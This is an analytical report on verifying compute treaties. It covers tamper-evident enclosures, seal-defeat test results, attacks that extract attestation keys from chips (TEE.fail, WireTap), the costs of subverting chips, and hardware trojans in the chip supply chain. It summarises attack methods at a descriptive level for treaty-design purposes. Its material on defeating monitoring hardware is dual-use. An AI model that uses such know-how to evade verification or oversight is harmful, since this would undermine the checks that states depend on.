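A device with a physically unclonable function (PUF) does not need to store a key while the power is off. It derives the key from small, random manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose. In a PUF enclosure, these differences are in the mesh. Each time the device starts, a circuit measures the mesh at many points and computes a key from the readings. The readings drift slightly with temperature and age, so the circuit corrects small errors to get the same key every time. It then uses the key to decrypt the device's other secrets. A hole in the cover should change the readings too much for the correction to work, leaving the secrets encrypted.

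Such a cover can protect a device in a warehouse without needing a battery. But computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running device that already has the key in memory. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that switches to continuous monitoring once it has computed the key, and deletes the key if it detects tampering. An attacker might also read the key from the wiring while the device is using the key. Petrie and Aarne propose placing that wiring where nobody could reach it without destroying the cover.

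PUFs are less reliable for disabling chips. The key would have to protect something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. A state that obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it to restart every chip it had opened.

### What certification leaves untested

The most established tamper-responsive products are hardware security modules, sealed devices that store keys and use them on request, for example to approve bank payments. The US standard FIPS 140-3 sets four levels of physical protection for such equipment:

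- Level 1: ordinary commercial components with no special protection.
- Level 2: seals or coatings that show signs of tampering.
- Level 3: a strong enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4: an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, with protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

An accredited laboratory checks a specific version of a product against these requirements. A treaty verifier would need two kinds of evidence that this certification does not provide: results from years of attacks on the product with a state's budget, and an estimate of what it would cost to break a thousand units after breaking the first.

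In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the manufacturers reveal little about the devices' defences. The makers of Precursor, a secure handheld computer, warn that the lack of a known exploit is not evidence of strong security (bunniestudios, *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*).

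A physical rating also does not cover every program that runs inside the enclosure. An older IBM device, the 4758, had the top rating for its hardware, but in 2001 Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed that a flaw in its banking software exposed its keys. An attacker needed about 20 minutes of access, an insider's permissions and about $1,000 of equipment, and could leave the enclosure intact.

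### Enclosing an AI server

An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat well. An enclosure that also surrounds the cooling plate needs another way to let the heat out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest vents filled with metal-coated foam, which would let air through but block any straight line of sight into the enclosure. Radio sensing could detect changes to the foam. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe would need to cross the wall.

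*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the fast connections between chips as a similar obstacle, because they also link the inside of the enclosure to the outside. The device would have to encrypt whatever it sends over those connections, or an attacker could read or alter the data. A single modern network card handles up to 800 gigabits per second, and the encryption would have to keep up with that rate.

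A larger enclosure can keep many of these cables inside. It is also quicker to design, since it does not have to fit closely around each model of chip. But the more chips it contains, the more often one of them will fail. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 Nvidia H100s had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one per chip every 5.8 years. The table applies this rate to enclosures of different sizes and assumes 1.2 kilowatts of heat per chip.

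| Enclosure | Chips inside | Heat to remove | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | 5.8 years |
| Server | 8 | 9.6 kW | 9 months |
| Rack | 72 | 86 kW | 29 days |
| Data centre | 100,000 | 120 MW | 30 minutes |

Many interruptions require only a restart. If one in ten required a new chip, a sealed rack would lose about four of its 72 chips in three years. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare chips so that nobody has to open the enclosure. This would be easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through a central hub, than in Google's grids of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between others. However, an attacker who gets through a large enclosure reaches every chip inside.

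The largest enclosure is the data centre itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is about protecting AI models, requires shielded racks for the most sensitive systems and entrances that stop one person from following another in. These measures protect the owner from intruders, but a treaty verifier would have to watch the same doors to monitor the owner.

False alarms are costly if the response destroys the chip. If each enclosure triggered by accident only once a century, a data centre with 100,000 separately enclosed chips would lose about 1,000 of them a year, or 3% over three years. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne consider a 1–2% increase in costs acceptable in typical cases, and 5% if regulations require the hardware. Accidental triggering could use up much of that allowance, even without counting the price of the enclosures. It could also hide an attack, because a state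 that ruined 50 chips while learning to open the enclosures could report them as accidents.

A state that learns to open one enclosure may be able to open thousands of the same design. O'Gara and colleagues propose varying the design so that one method works on only some chips. They also expect owners to replace AI chips after about three years, which would let manufacturers correct known flaws in the next generation. However, they note that the microscopes and ion beams used in such attacks are becoming cheaper.

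### Designs and prototypes

The most detailed public plan is for the flexHEG enclosure. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with a tamper-evident version, which probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. They estimate that adapting existing methods to AI chips would take two to ten person-years of work, and that data centres could have the enclosure within one to three years. Ideally, outside experts would try to break it before it is deployed. But they think states can probably defeat the best tamper-responsive enclosures available today.

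There is little public evidence about working prototypes. When Cankaya and colleagues mention tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, they cite the 2026 website of the company TamperSec. The company says its enclosure prevents changes to a chip even at the nanometre scale. No public test results appear to support that claim, so a verifier could not yet rely on it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

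### Seals and their test record

Seals are much cheaper, and inspectors have long experience with them. American Scientist (2006) describes examples ranging from an ancient clay envelope, stamped by the witnesses to a contract, to fibre-optic loops on containers of nuclear material. The IAEA has installed more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

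A seal needs a unique identity, or a state could break it and attach a duplicate. Wasil and colleagues note that every IAEA seal has its own identifier. A printed number is easy to copy, so some seals also have a random physical feature. With one type, the inspector threads a loop of many thin optical fibres through a latch and closes a clasp, which cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shining through the remaining fibres produces a pattern of dots, which the inspector photographs and compares with a second photograph taken at the next visit. A similar loop could secure the door of a server rack.

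Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing whether seals reveal tampering. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covers 79 designs without electronics, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security. The team defeated all of them with quick, simple methods. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, reports the same result for 94 seals, including electronic ones. The team continued the tests in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), and by 2006 it had studied 244 designs, about a fifth of which had some role in nuclear safeguards. The median time for the fastest attack on each seal was 43 seconds, and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5.

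More expensive seals were hardly better. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that an extra dollar in price added less than a second to the average time needed to defeat a seal. In most attacks, the attacker opened the genuine seal, closed it again and repaired any damage. A unique identity gives little protection against this, because the inspector still finds the original seal in place.

The attack times are for people who had already worked out and practised the attack, but a treaty cheater could practise too. At 43 seconds per server, one person could open and reclose the seals on 10,000 servers in about 120 hours, so seals alone would not slow a state down much. Petrie and Aarne accept that some seals can be broken, so their case for tamper-evident enclosures depends on cameras and visits, and on how long it takes to alter the chips themselves.

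The tests are at least two decades old, so newer seals may perform better than those tested. The Los Alamos team thought that small, cheap changes could greatly improve many of the designs. Better use of existing seals would also help, according to *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (Johnston, 2001). But *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) concludes that any seal can be defeated and that manufacturers and users typically overestimate how hard theirs are to defeat.

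*New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposes a different kind of seal, called an "anti-evidence" seal, that could make it harder to hide evidence of tampering before an inspector arrives. It contains secret information from the start and erases it when someone opens the seal. The attacker would then have to restore information they had never seen, which is much harder than repairing a scratch. Tamper-responsive enclosures use the same principle when they erase a key.

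### Cameras

A camera can record someone opening a seal, however well that person repairs it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras in data centres to check that nobody removes, adds, swaps or modifies chips. Harack and colleagues would add infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and motion sensors. Carefully designed, these devices can reveal tampering without revealing what the chips are computing, so the prover has less reason to object. Baker would extend video surveillance to storage sites and deliveries, because a state might otherwise alter chips before they reach the data centre.

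Cameras cannot show what happens inside a closed server, and their footage is hard to interpret if technicians often open servers for legitimate reasons. At Meta's failure rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day. Even if only one in ten required a new chip, technicians would make about five replacements a day, and each would be an opportunity to disguise tampering as a repair.

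### What inspection must add

An enclosure or seal can only preserve the condition of the hardware inside. If the state altered a chip beforehand, the enclosure would protect the altered chip, even from inspectors. Inspectors therefore need to examine the hardware before the enclosure is closed. Harack and colleagues expect intensive inspections at the start, followed by occasional visits when the prover wants to change its equipment, when the verifier demands a check, or at random.

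Inspectors would also have to investigate devices that stop responding. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device frequently send an "all OK" signal. If the signal stops, inspectors should collect the device and find out whether it failed by accident or was attacked. At one false trigger per enclosure per century, inspectors would have to investigate about 1,000 devices a year at a data centre with 100,000 enclosed chips.

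Petrie and Aarne also call for maintenance rules that prevent repairs from concealing tampering. Technicians could, for example, replace a whole sealed unit in front of the cameras and leave the faulty one in joint custody until inspectors open it.

The Los Alamos team repaired seals so well that a quick look at each one is not enough. Inspectors should replace a random sample of seals and examine the removed ones in a laboratory. Baker recommends inspecting at short notice, which would leave less time to repair damaged seals. Inspections must also be frequent enough for others to respond to a broken seal within the critical time.

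## Can security built into AI chips hold against the chips' owner?

A state that gets past the seals, cameras and enclosures still has to defeat the chip's own security. As long as the device key stays secret and the approved software keeps running, the chip will report its work accurately even in the state's own laboratory. Baker and colleagues think security features built into AI chips could eventually verify their use more precisely than any other method, because inspectors using sensors and network taps can only infer from outside what a chip is computing. But they also think these features have severe, unsolved security problems.

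### From device key to signed record

A signed record of a chip's work is only as reliable as the steps that produce it. The device key identifies the chip, secure boot loads the approved software, attestation shows the verifier which software is running, and that software logs and signs the work. Suppose a state is training a forbidden model on 1,000 declared chips and wants the verifier to believe the chips are running a permitted chatbot. The state could attack any of these steps, and each attack would give the verifier a different false belief.

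- Device key: the state copies the key out of the chip. An ordinary computer then signs reports about the chatbot while the chip trains the forbidden model. The verifier believes that the reports came from the chip.
- Secure boot: the state makes the chip load altered system software. The signatures are genuine, but the altered software controls what the chip signs. The verifier believes that the approved logging software is in charge.
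- Attestation: the chip loads the approved software, passes a check, and runs other software until the next one. The verifier believes that the approved software was running all month.
- Signed record: the key and the software are sound, but the log is incomplete. For example, the server's main processor might send the AI chip instructions that never enter the log. The verifier believes that the log covers everything the chip did.

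Copying the key does the most damage, because the state can then fake the other three steps as well.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to catch a state that changes a chip's software between checks. A counter on the chip could advance with every clock cycle that runs without approved firmware. The verifier could demand attestations at random times and allow too little time for the state to switch the software back. An electricity meter could help confirm that the chip had been running continuously.

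Altered firmware is harder to detect, because firmware normally attests to itself and a well-made fake might hide the changes. Inspectors may have to take some chips apart and examine the memory that holds the first start-up instructions. The verifier also has to know which hash to expect from unaltered firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the verifier distrusts the chip's designer, both sides simulate a correct start-up together and record the result.

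### What one stolen key is worth

O'Gara and colleagues want each chip to generate its own key, because if a key is generated elsewhere and copied onto the chip, another copy might remain outside it.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many devices share it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, demonstrated the worst case on Secret, a blockchain network designed for confidential computation. All the computers that validate its transactions share one master key. They extracted a key from one computer and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network.

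If every chip has its own key and the verifier keeps a register of them, one stolen key lets the state impersonate only one chip. A chip can do at most 720 hours of work in 30 days, so a key used to sign for 7,200 hours would look suspicious. To disguise the work of 10,000 chips, the state would need about 10,000 keys. The verifier could also revoke a stolen key and stop accepting its signatures, but it would first have to suspect the theft.

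Without a register, separate keys provide much less protection. Chuang and colleagues extracted a manufacturer-approved key from one Intel server and used it to approve signing keys of their own. They could then use any machine to sign any report they liked. A verifier that accepted every key with the manufacturer's approval could not tell how many real chips had produced the reports.

### A mixed record

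Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips. Earlier products have a mixed record, and chip companies neglect some important security practices. Better security often reduces performance. The verifier may distrust the companies that design and make the chips, and the prover controls the place where they run. Most hardware flaws cannot be fixed once the chip leaves the factory.

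Individual researchers with small budgets have several times broken security built by leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module they could get hold of. That may mainly reflect which modules they could obtain, since nobody had publicly broken the four top-rated devices that Petrie and Aarne counted in 2025.

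Some claimed breaks are less serious than they first appear. In August 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted two root keys from an older line of Intel processors that support SGX, an Intel form of confidential computing. According to Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw*, each processor with SGX has its own pair of these keys, one for attestation and one for protecting stored data. Mithril Security concluded that SGX as a whole remained secure.

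Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. (A root of trust is the part of a chip on which its other security checks depend.) The figure is hard to interpret because Intel has a commercial interest in how it compares with AMD, and because a company that searches harder will find more flaws. It also does not show how many of the flaws would let an owner extract a key. But it suggests that a new design will probably contain flaws its makers have missed.

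AI chips may get less outside testing than they need. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. In 2025 Nvidia had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies that had such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw, so a state with a billion-dollar budget could easily outbid them. Nvidia's AI chips also had no region used only for security and relied instead on a processor that also did other work.

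### The 2025 attacks on server processors

The clearest recent evidence comes from servers' main processors, which work alongside the AI chips. In 2025 two research groups published physical attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both attacks affected Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use an older type of memory. The WireTap researchers extracted attestation keys. An attacker with such a key could pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware, according to a passage quoted in *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*.

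In October 2025 Chuang and colleagues extended this work to newer servers with an attack called TEE.fail. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected part of a processor that makes confidential computing possible.) They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that had Intel's highest trust rating. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted secret signing keys from a program that confidential computing was supposed to protect.

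The attack requires physical access to the server, which a treaty cheater already has. Earlier researchers had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and ordinary soldering tools. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and describes a forged report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its description of the software was nonsense.

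The researchers could also defeat a check on AI chips without needing to extract a key from one. Having broken the server's attestation, they presented the attestation of an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own. They could then run AI programs without protection and still pass the check for Nvidia's confidential computing. Under a treaty, a state might similarly submit a compliant chip's report to hide what another chip was doing. To prevent this, the verifier would need to tie each AI chip's report to a particular registered server, and that server's processor would also have to be secure.

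Intel and AMD do not treat these attacks as faults in their products. Intel repeated in its announcement that such physical attacks are outside the scope of what it protects against. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise announced no plans for a fix. Intel has also indicated that it cannot correct the weakness in existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to remain usable for the foreseeable future.

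The companies' decision to exclude physical access suits an ordinary cloud service but not a treaty, where the operator is the suspect. Some commercial customers distrust the operator too. Moore, a security specialist quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), was surprised that the companies would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

Users of the technology have responded by adding other checks. Meta told the same article's author that extra protections in WhatsApp would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD processors. Chuang and colleagues also describe checking that a processor is in a trusted cloud company's building, and accepting only listed processors in places known to be secure. A treaty could use such a list only if inspectors or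 cameras watched the servers, because the state being verified may also control the cloud company.

### Evidence that chips can improve

Phones show that hardware security can become much stronger. "Jailbreaking" an iPhone means getting round its restrictions on software, including secure boot, and the attacker is usually the phone's owner. Jailbreaks were common in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones whose owners had not updated the operating system for several years.

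The comparison with phones is encouraging, because a phone's owner also has the device and unlimited time with it. But a state would not need to rely on publicly known methods. Phone owners also rarely have a semiconductor laboratory, and Apple has strong reasons to resist them. A chip company controlled by a cheating state might help the attacker instead.

Some of the weaknesses in server processors come from choices that designers could reverse. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier confidential computing for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but could cover only 512 megabytes. The server version gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte. AI chips also need large, fast memories, so their designers would face the same trade-off.

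A small, separate security module could avoid part of this conflict. O'Gara and colleagues describe one that only stores keys, encrypts data, and creates and checks signatures. Because it shares little with the rest of the chip and does few things, engineers could test it more thoroughly and perhaps prove mathematically that some kinds of attack are impossible. The module could protect the device key, but the verifier would still need other evidence that the log was true.

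### One chip at a time, or all at once

Even a successful attack may be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. The total cost has two parts: a fixed amount for finding the method and equipping a laboratory, and a further amount for each chip. As a purely illustrative example, suppose the laboratory costs $50 million and each chip costs another $10,000 to subvert. For n chips, the total is

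$50 million + $10,000 × n.

Subverting 10,000 chips would therefore cost $150 million, half the chips' $300 million price at $30,000 each. The last column of the table covers the case where the same $50 million instead buys a method that works on every chip at almost no extra cost.

| Chips | Price of the hardware | Cost of attacking each chip | Cost if one break works on every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
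| 1,000 | $30 million | $60 million | $50 million |
| 10,000 | $300 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | $1.05 billion | $50 million |

A state could also buy chips secretly and leave the declared ones alone, so the cost of an attack is usefully compared with the price of the hardware. If secret chips cost the normal price, attacking declared chips one by one is cheaper when the state needs more than 2,500. Designers could make attacking no cheaper than buying for a project of 10,000 chips by raising the cost of each attack from $10,000 to $25,000. But a state would consider more than price. With the $1 billion budget of an OC5 attacker, it could subvert 95,000 chips at $10,000 each, even if buying them secretly would be cheaper or easier.

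With a method that works on every chip, subverting 100,000 chips would cost $500 each, less than 2% of their price, and making each chip harder to open would not help. A flaw in the shared start-up software or a key common to all the chips could make such a method possible. An attack through software might also leave no physical trace for inspectors to find.

Varying the design, as O'Gara and colleagues propose, would raise the cost again. If the 10,000 chips were divided equally among ten designs, and each design cost a separate $50 million to break, subverting all of them would cost $500 million, more than the hardware is worth. But a state that needed only 1,000 chips could break one design for $50 million, and the parties would have to check ten designs for flaws instead of one.

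TEE.fail falls between the two cases, because an attacker has to handle each server but can do so cheaply. With eight AI chips per server, 10,000 chips occupy 1,250 servers. At 15 minutes per server, one technician would need about 310 hours to attack them all. Even if every server needed its own $1,000 of equipment, the total would be $1.25 million, or about 0.4% of the price of the AI chips. This calculation covers only the main processors, and the attack would cost more if the verifier also required a trustworthy signature from each AI chip. But it suggests that $10,000 per chip may be far too high an estimate for hardware that was not designed to resist its owner.

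### Replacing flawed chips

If a serious flaw becomes known, the parties have to decide what to do with the chips that contain it. Some flaws are permanent even in firmware, because the first start-up instructions are often stored in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in Apple devices.

Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly that many data-centre chips in 2023, and the world's stock has grown since. Replacing all 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted would cost about $600 billion at the same price, although many of them have different prices. In the example above, a state that spent $50 million on a universal break could leave the other parties needing to spend $120 billion on replacement chips.

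Replacing the chips would also be slow. Even if factories could match Nvidia's 2023 output and made nothing else, they would need about a year to produce four million new chips. In the earlier example of timely detection, a state with 100,000 subverted chips could finish its training run in 145 days, well before all the chips were replaced.

The parties might instead stop using the flawed chips, or keep them running and rely on other kinds of verification. Stopping would be expensive for honest states, which might then be reluctant to report flaws. Baker and colleagues suggest starting a treaty with methods closer to being ready and adding on-chip verification later, perhaps when owners replace their chips anyway. They also discuss putting the security functions in separate devices, which the parties could improve without redesigning the AI chips.

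### If the cryptography fails

Attestation also relies on the assumption that computing a chip's private key from its public key, which anyone may know, is infeasible. An attacker who found a practical way to do it could forge the chip's signatures without touching the chip. The register of public keys normally limits the damage from a theft, but this attacker could use it to find more keys to break.

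This risk became more prominent on 2 December 2026, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

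Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

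The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so their statement does not show that any attestation scheme is broken. Outside specialists disagree about what the official advice implies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of signature and encryption methods, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident because the NSA's earlier guidance already recommended the alternatives that the new advice allows. The new advice does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken or weakened (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

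If Valsorda is right, attestation schemes that sign with those curves could become vulnerable. How much that would help a cheating state depends on how much computing time it takes to break each key. If every key took months on a large computer, impersonating 10,000 chips might be impractical. But a state would need to break only one key to sign false firmware for every chip that accepts that key's signatures.

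A treaty should therefore require chips whose cryptography can be changed without replacing the hardware. Hurst advises buyers to ask how a device's owner could change the algorithm that checks its firmware. If the owner would have to replace the circuit board, a mathematical discovery that breaks the algorithm could force that replacement, just as a hardware flaw could. The NSA has also warned of "costly hardware replacement" for equipment bought without post-quantum protection.

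One change of cryptographic method may not be enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, though no working system was affected. In late November the company published theoretical results on lattices, the type of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The company said the results had no practical consequences for current security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods.

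During any such change, each chip has to stop accepting the old signatures as well as start accepting the new ones. Otherwise, a state that could forge the old signatures could still load false firmware. The verifier should also keep its own dated copies of attestations, because a state that can forge signatures can put any date on a new statement but cannot alter the copies the verifier already holds.

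## Can rival states trust the same chip?

A state that helps to supply a monitoring chip can build in a weakness from the start instead of attacking the chip later. If an American company makes the chip that monitors a Chinese data centre, China would worry that the chip secretly leaks model weights. If a Chinese company makes it, the United States would worry about a hidden switch that replaces true reports with false ones. Either supplier would have to show the other side that the chip contains no hidden malicious function. Anderson, Irvine and Schell, who study the deliberate subversion of computer systems, describe proving the absence of such a function as the most fundamental aspect of the security problem.

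Ordinary testing cannot prove that a chip has no hidden function. An attacker could design the function to stay off until the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. The attacker would have to send that number only once, but a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

### Where a state could alter a chip

Security researchers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware trojan. A state could introduce one, or achieve the same effect by other means, at several points between the first design and the data centre:

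- Design files: an engineer, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, adds a function to the design itself. The finished chips match their design perfectly, so comparing the two reveals nothing.
- Design tools: software turns the engineers' description into a layout of transistors and wires. Altered software could add circuitry that appears in no file the engineers wrote.
- Fabrication: a factory employee, or someone who intercepts the files on their way to the factory, changes the layout or the manufacturing process.
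- Packaging: the firm that mounts the chip swaps it for another or adds a component beside it.
- Firmware: whoever loads the start-up software and secret keys loads altered software or keeps a copy of the keys.
- Delivery: someone exchanges the finished device for an altered one.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) scores the threat of a trojan according to which participants collude. A conspiracy between the designer, the manufacturer and the firm that combines the circuit blocks scores 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores only rank the threats by severity. A designer is more dangerous than a manufacturer because they know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that tests are very unlikely to hit. A manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout,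 where inspectors may notice it.

Treaty inspections create another opportunity for tampering, because the host wants to examine any equipment that inspectors bring. Under New START, inspectors had to send their radiation detectors to the host country 30 days ahead, and the host could spend up to eight hours partly dismantling them, with an inspector present. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, assume that a host could defeat most seals and passwords undetected. They suggest that inspectors run a device through a secret random series of settings before handing it over, then repeat the series when they get it back and compare the results. In a trial with a radiation detector, this exposed two kinds of tampering that a check of the main program's code would have missed. But the method can only detect changes made after the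 first run, so it would miss a trojan that was there from the start.

### Why clean source code is not enough

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why reading a program's source code cannot rule out a hidden function. A compiler is the software that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Thompson described a compiler that inserts a secret way in whenever it translates the login program. Whenever it translates a new version of the compiler, it inserts the code that does this, along with the code that copies both pieces into the next version. The attacker can then delete both pieces from the compiler's source code, and every later version will still contain them. Someone who read the source code of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong.

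Baker and colleagues draw the same lesson for firmware that attests to itself, and it applies equally to the tools that turn a chip's description into a layout. The verifier could rerun the tools on its own computers and check whether the layout matches, but Baker and colleagues warn that the tools may produce a different layout each time and that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

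### What a microscope can miss

A trojan can be extremely hard to see in a finished chip. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), the extended version of a 2013 conference paper, described a trojan made by changing the dopants in existing transistors, without adding any circuitry. According to Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans*, the altered circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers".

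The team tried the idea on the design of a random number generator in Intel processors. An attacker who can predict a chip's random numbers can guess the keys the chip makes from them. Such an attack would undermine O'Gara and colleagues' recommendation that each AI chip generate its own device key.

Better tests of the chip's output could catch this particular trojan. Metzger (2013) argued on a cryptography mailing list that chip companies should give users access to the generator's raw output so they can check it themselves. The processed numbers are less informative because they can look random even when an attacker can predict them. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) focuses on the chip's built-in self-test, which reduces many outputs to a short summary. A trojan can escape this test if its wrong outputs happen to produce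 the right summary. Neither remedy would reveal a trojan elsewhere on the chip that activates only on a rare trigger.

According to the 2015 paper, advanced microscopes could in theory detect altered dopants, but this would be extremely difficult in practice for large modern chips. The paper cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Adding circuits to detect trojans does not solve the problem, because the factory could alter those too.

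Inspectors could instead look for unexpected effects on a chip's power consumption, but this typically misses trojans smaller than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the chip's size. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a trojan with a few million could go unnoticed. That is more than enough for a useful function. In one design that Ansari describes, a block that checks signed licences needs fewer than 40,000 transistors.

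This evidence concerns what an attacker could do. Becker and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice, although a state that had planted one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Checking the design

Baker and colleagues propose several remedies, but each covers only part of a chip's route from design to data centre. The practical limits in the table are approximate.

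| Remedy | What the parties need | What it establishes | Main cost | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | The full design files and source code | What the chip should contain | Trade secrets and expert review | A small security module |
| Formal verification | The design and an exact specification | The design meets the specification for every input | Expert labour | A small module, or software with tens of thousands of lines |
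| Delayering and scanning | A random sample of finished chips | What the factory built | Destroyed chips and laboratory time | Published trials cover chips with hundreds of thousands of logic cells |
| Layout matching | The scans and the agreed layout | The sampled chips match the layout | Analysts' time to resolve false alarms | Reliability falls as features shrink |
| Joint oversight of manufacture | Observers with access to the factory and its records | The factory used the agreed files and process | Exposure of factory secrets | Depends more on access and expertise than on transistor count |

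Open designs for small security modules already exist. Two of them, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are candidates for the checking processor in a flexHEG. But the verifier would also have to confirm that the module really controls the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that a supplier could include a well-known open module as a decoy.

Publishing the design of a whole AI chip would expose valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' design information. The parties could instead examine the design confidentially on a secure computer, but they would first need one they both trusted.

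Formal verification suits rivals unusually well because each side can check a mathematical proof with its own software, without trusting whoever wrote it. However, the proof covers only what its specification includes. A proof that a module never releases its key through its normal outputs would not rule out a leak through its power consumption, unless the mathematical model included power. The proof also applies only to the design, so it cannot show that the factory built the chip as designed.

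Formal verification has also been slow to reach complex systems. The first industrial-strength operating system with a formally proved implementation, seL4, appeared only in 2009. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about small hypervisors, which keep several operating systems separate on one machine, because some have only tens of thousands of lines of code. One security expert told them that, after extensive auditing, such a program would be suitable even for high-stakes uses.

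### Checking the finished chip

A laboratory finds out what a factory built by removing the chip's layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Software then compares the images with the agreed layout. The verifier must also confirm that the layout matches the circuit the designers described. Baker and colleagues list this whole comparison as an open research problem.

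The best public evidence comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023). The team used four genuine chips with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so one member altered the design files and the others searched for differences between the files and the chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a row of logic cells, the small standard circuits that designers assemble into a chip. The software also raised 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells.

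Better microscopes would not solve the whole problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images with an improved method and found all 40 changes. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same, or nearly so, and do opposite things. Their method could not tell apart five such pairs on the 28-nanometre chip, more than on any of the others. In a simulated design for a small processor, swapping a handful of look-alike cells removed the barrier between ordinary programs and protected data. The researchers expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, and leading AI chips have much finer features than any of the four chips they studied.

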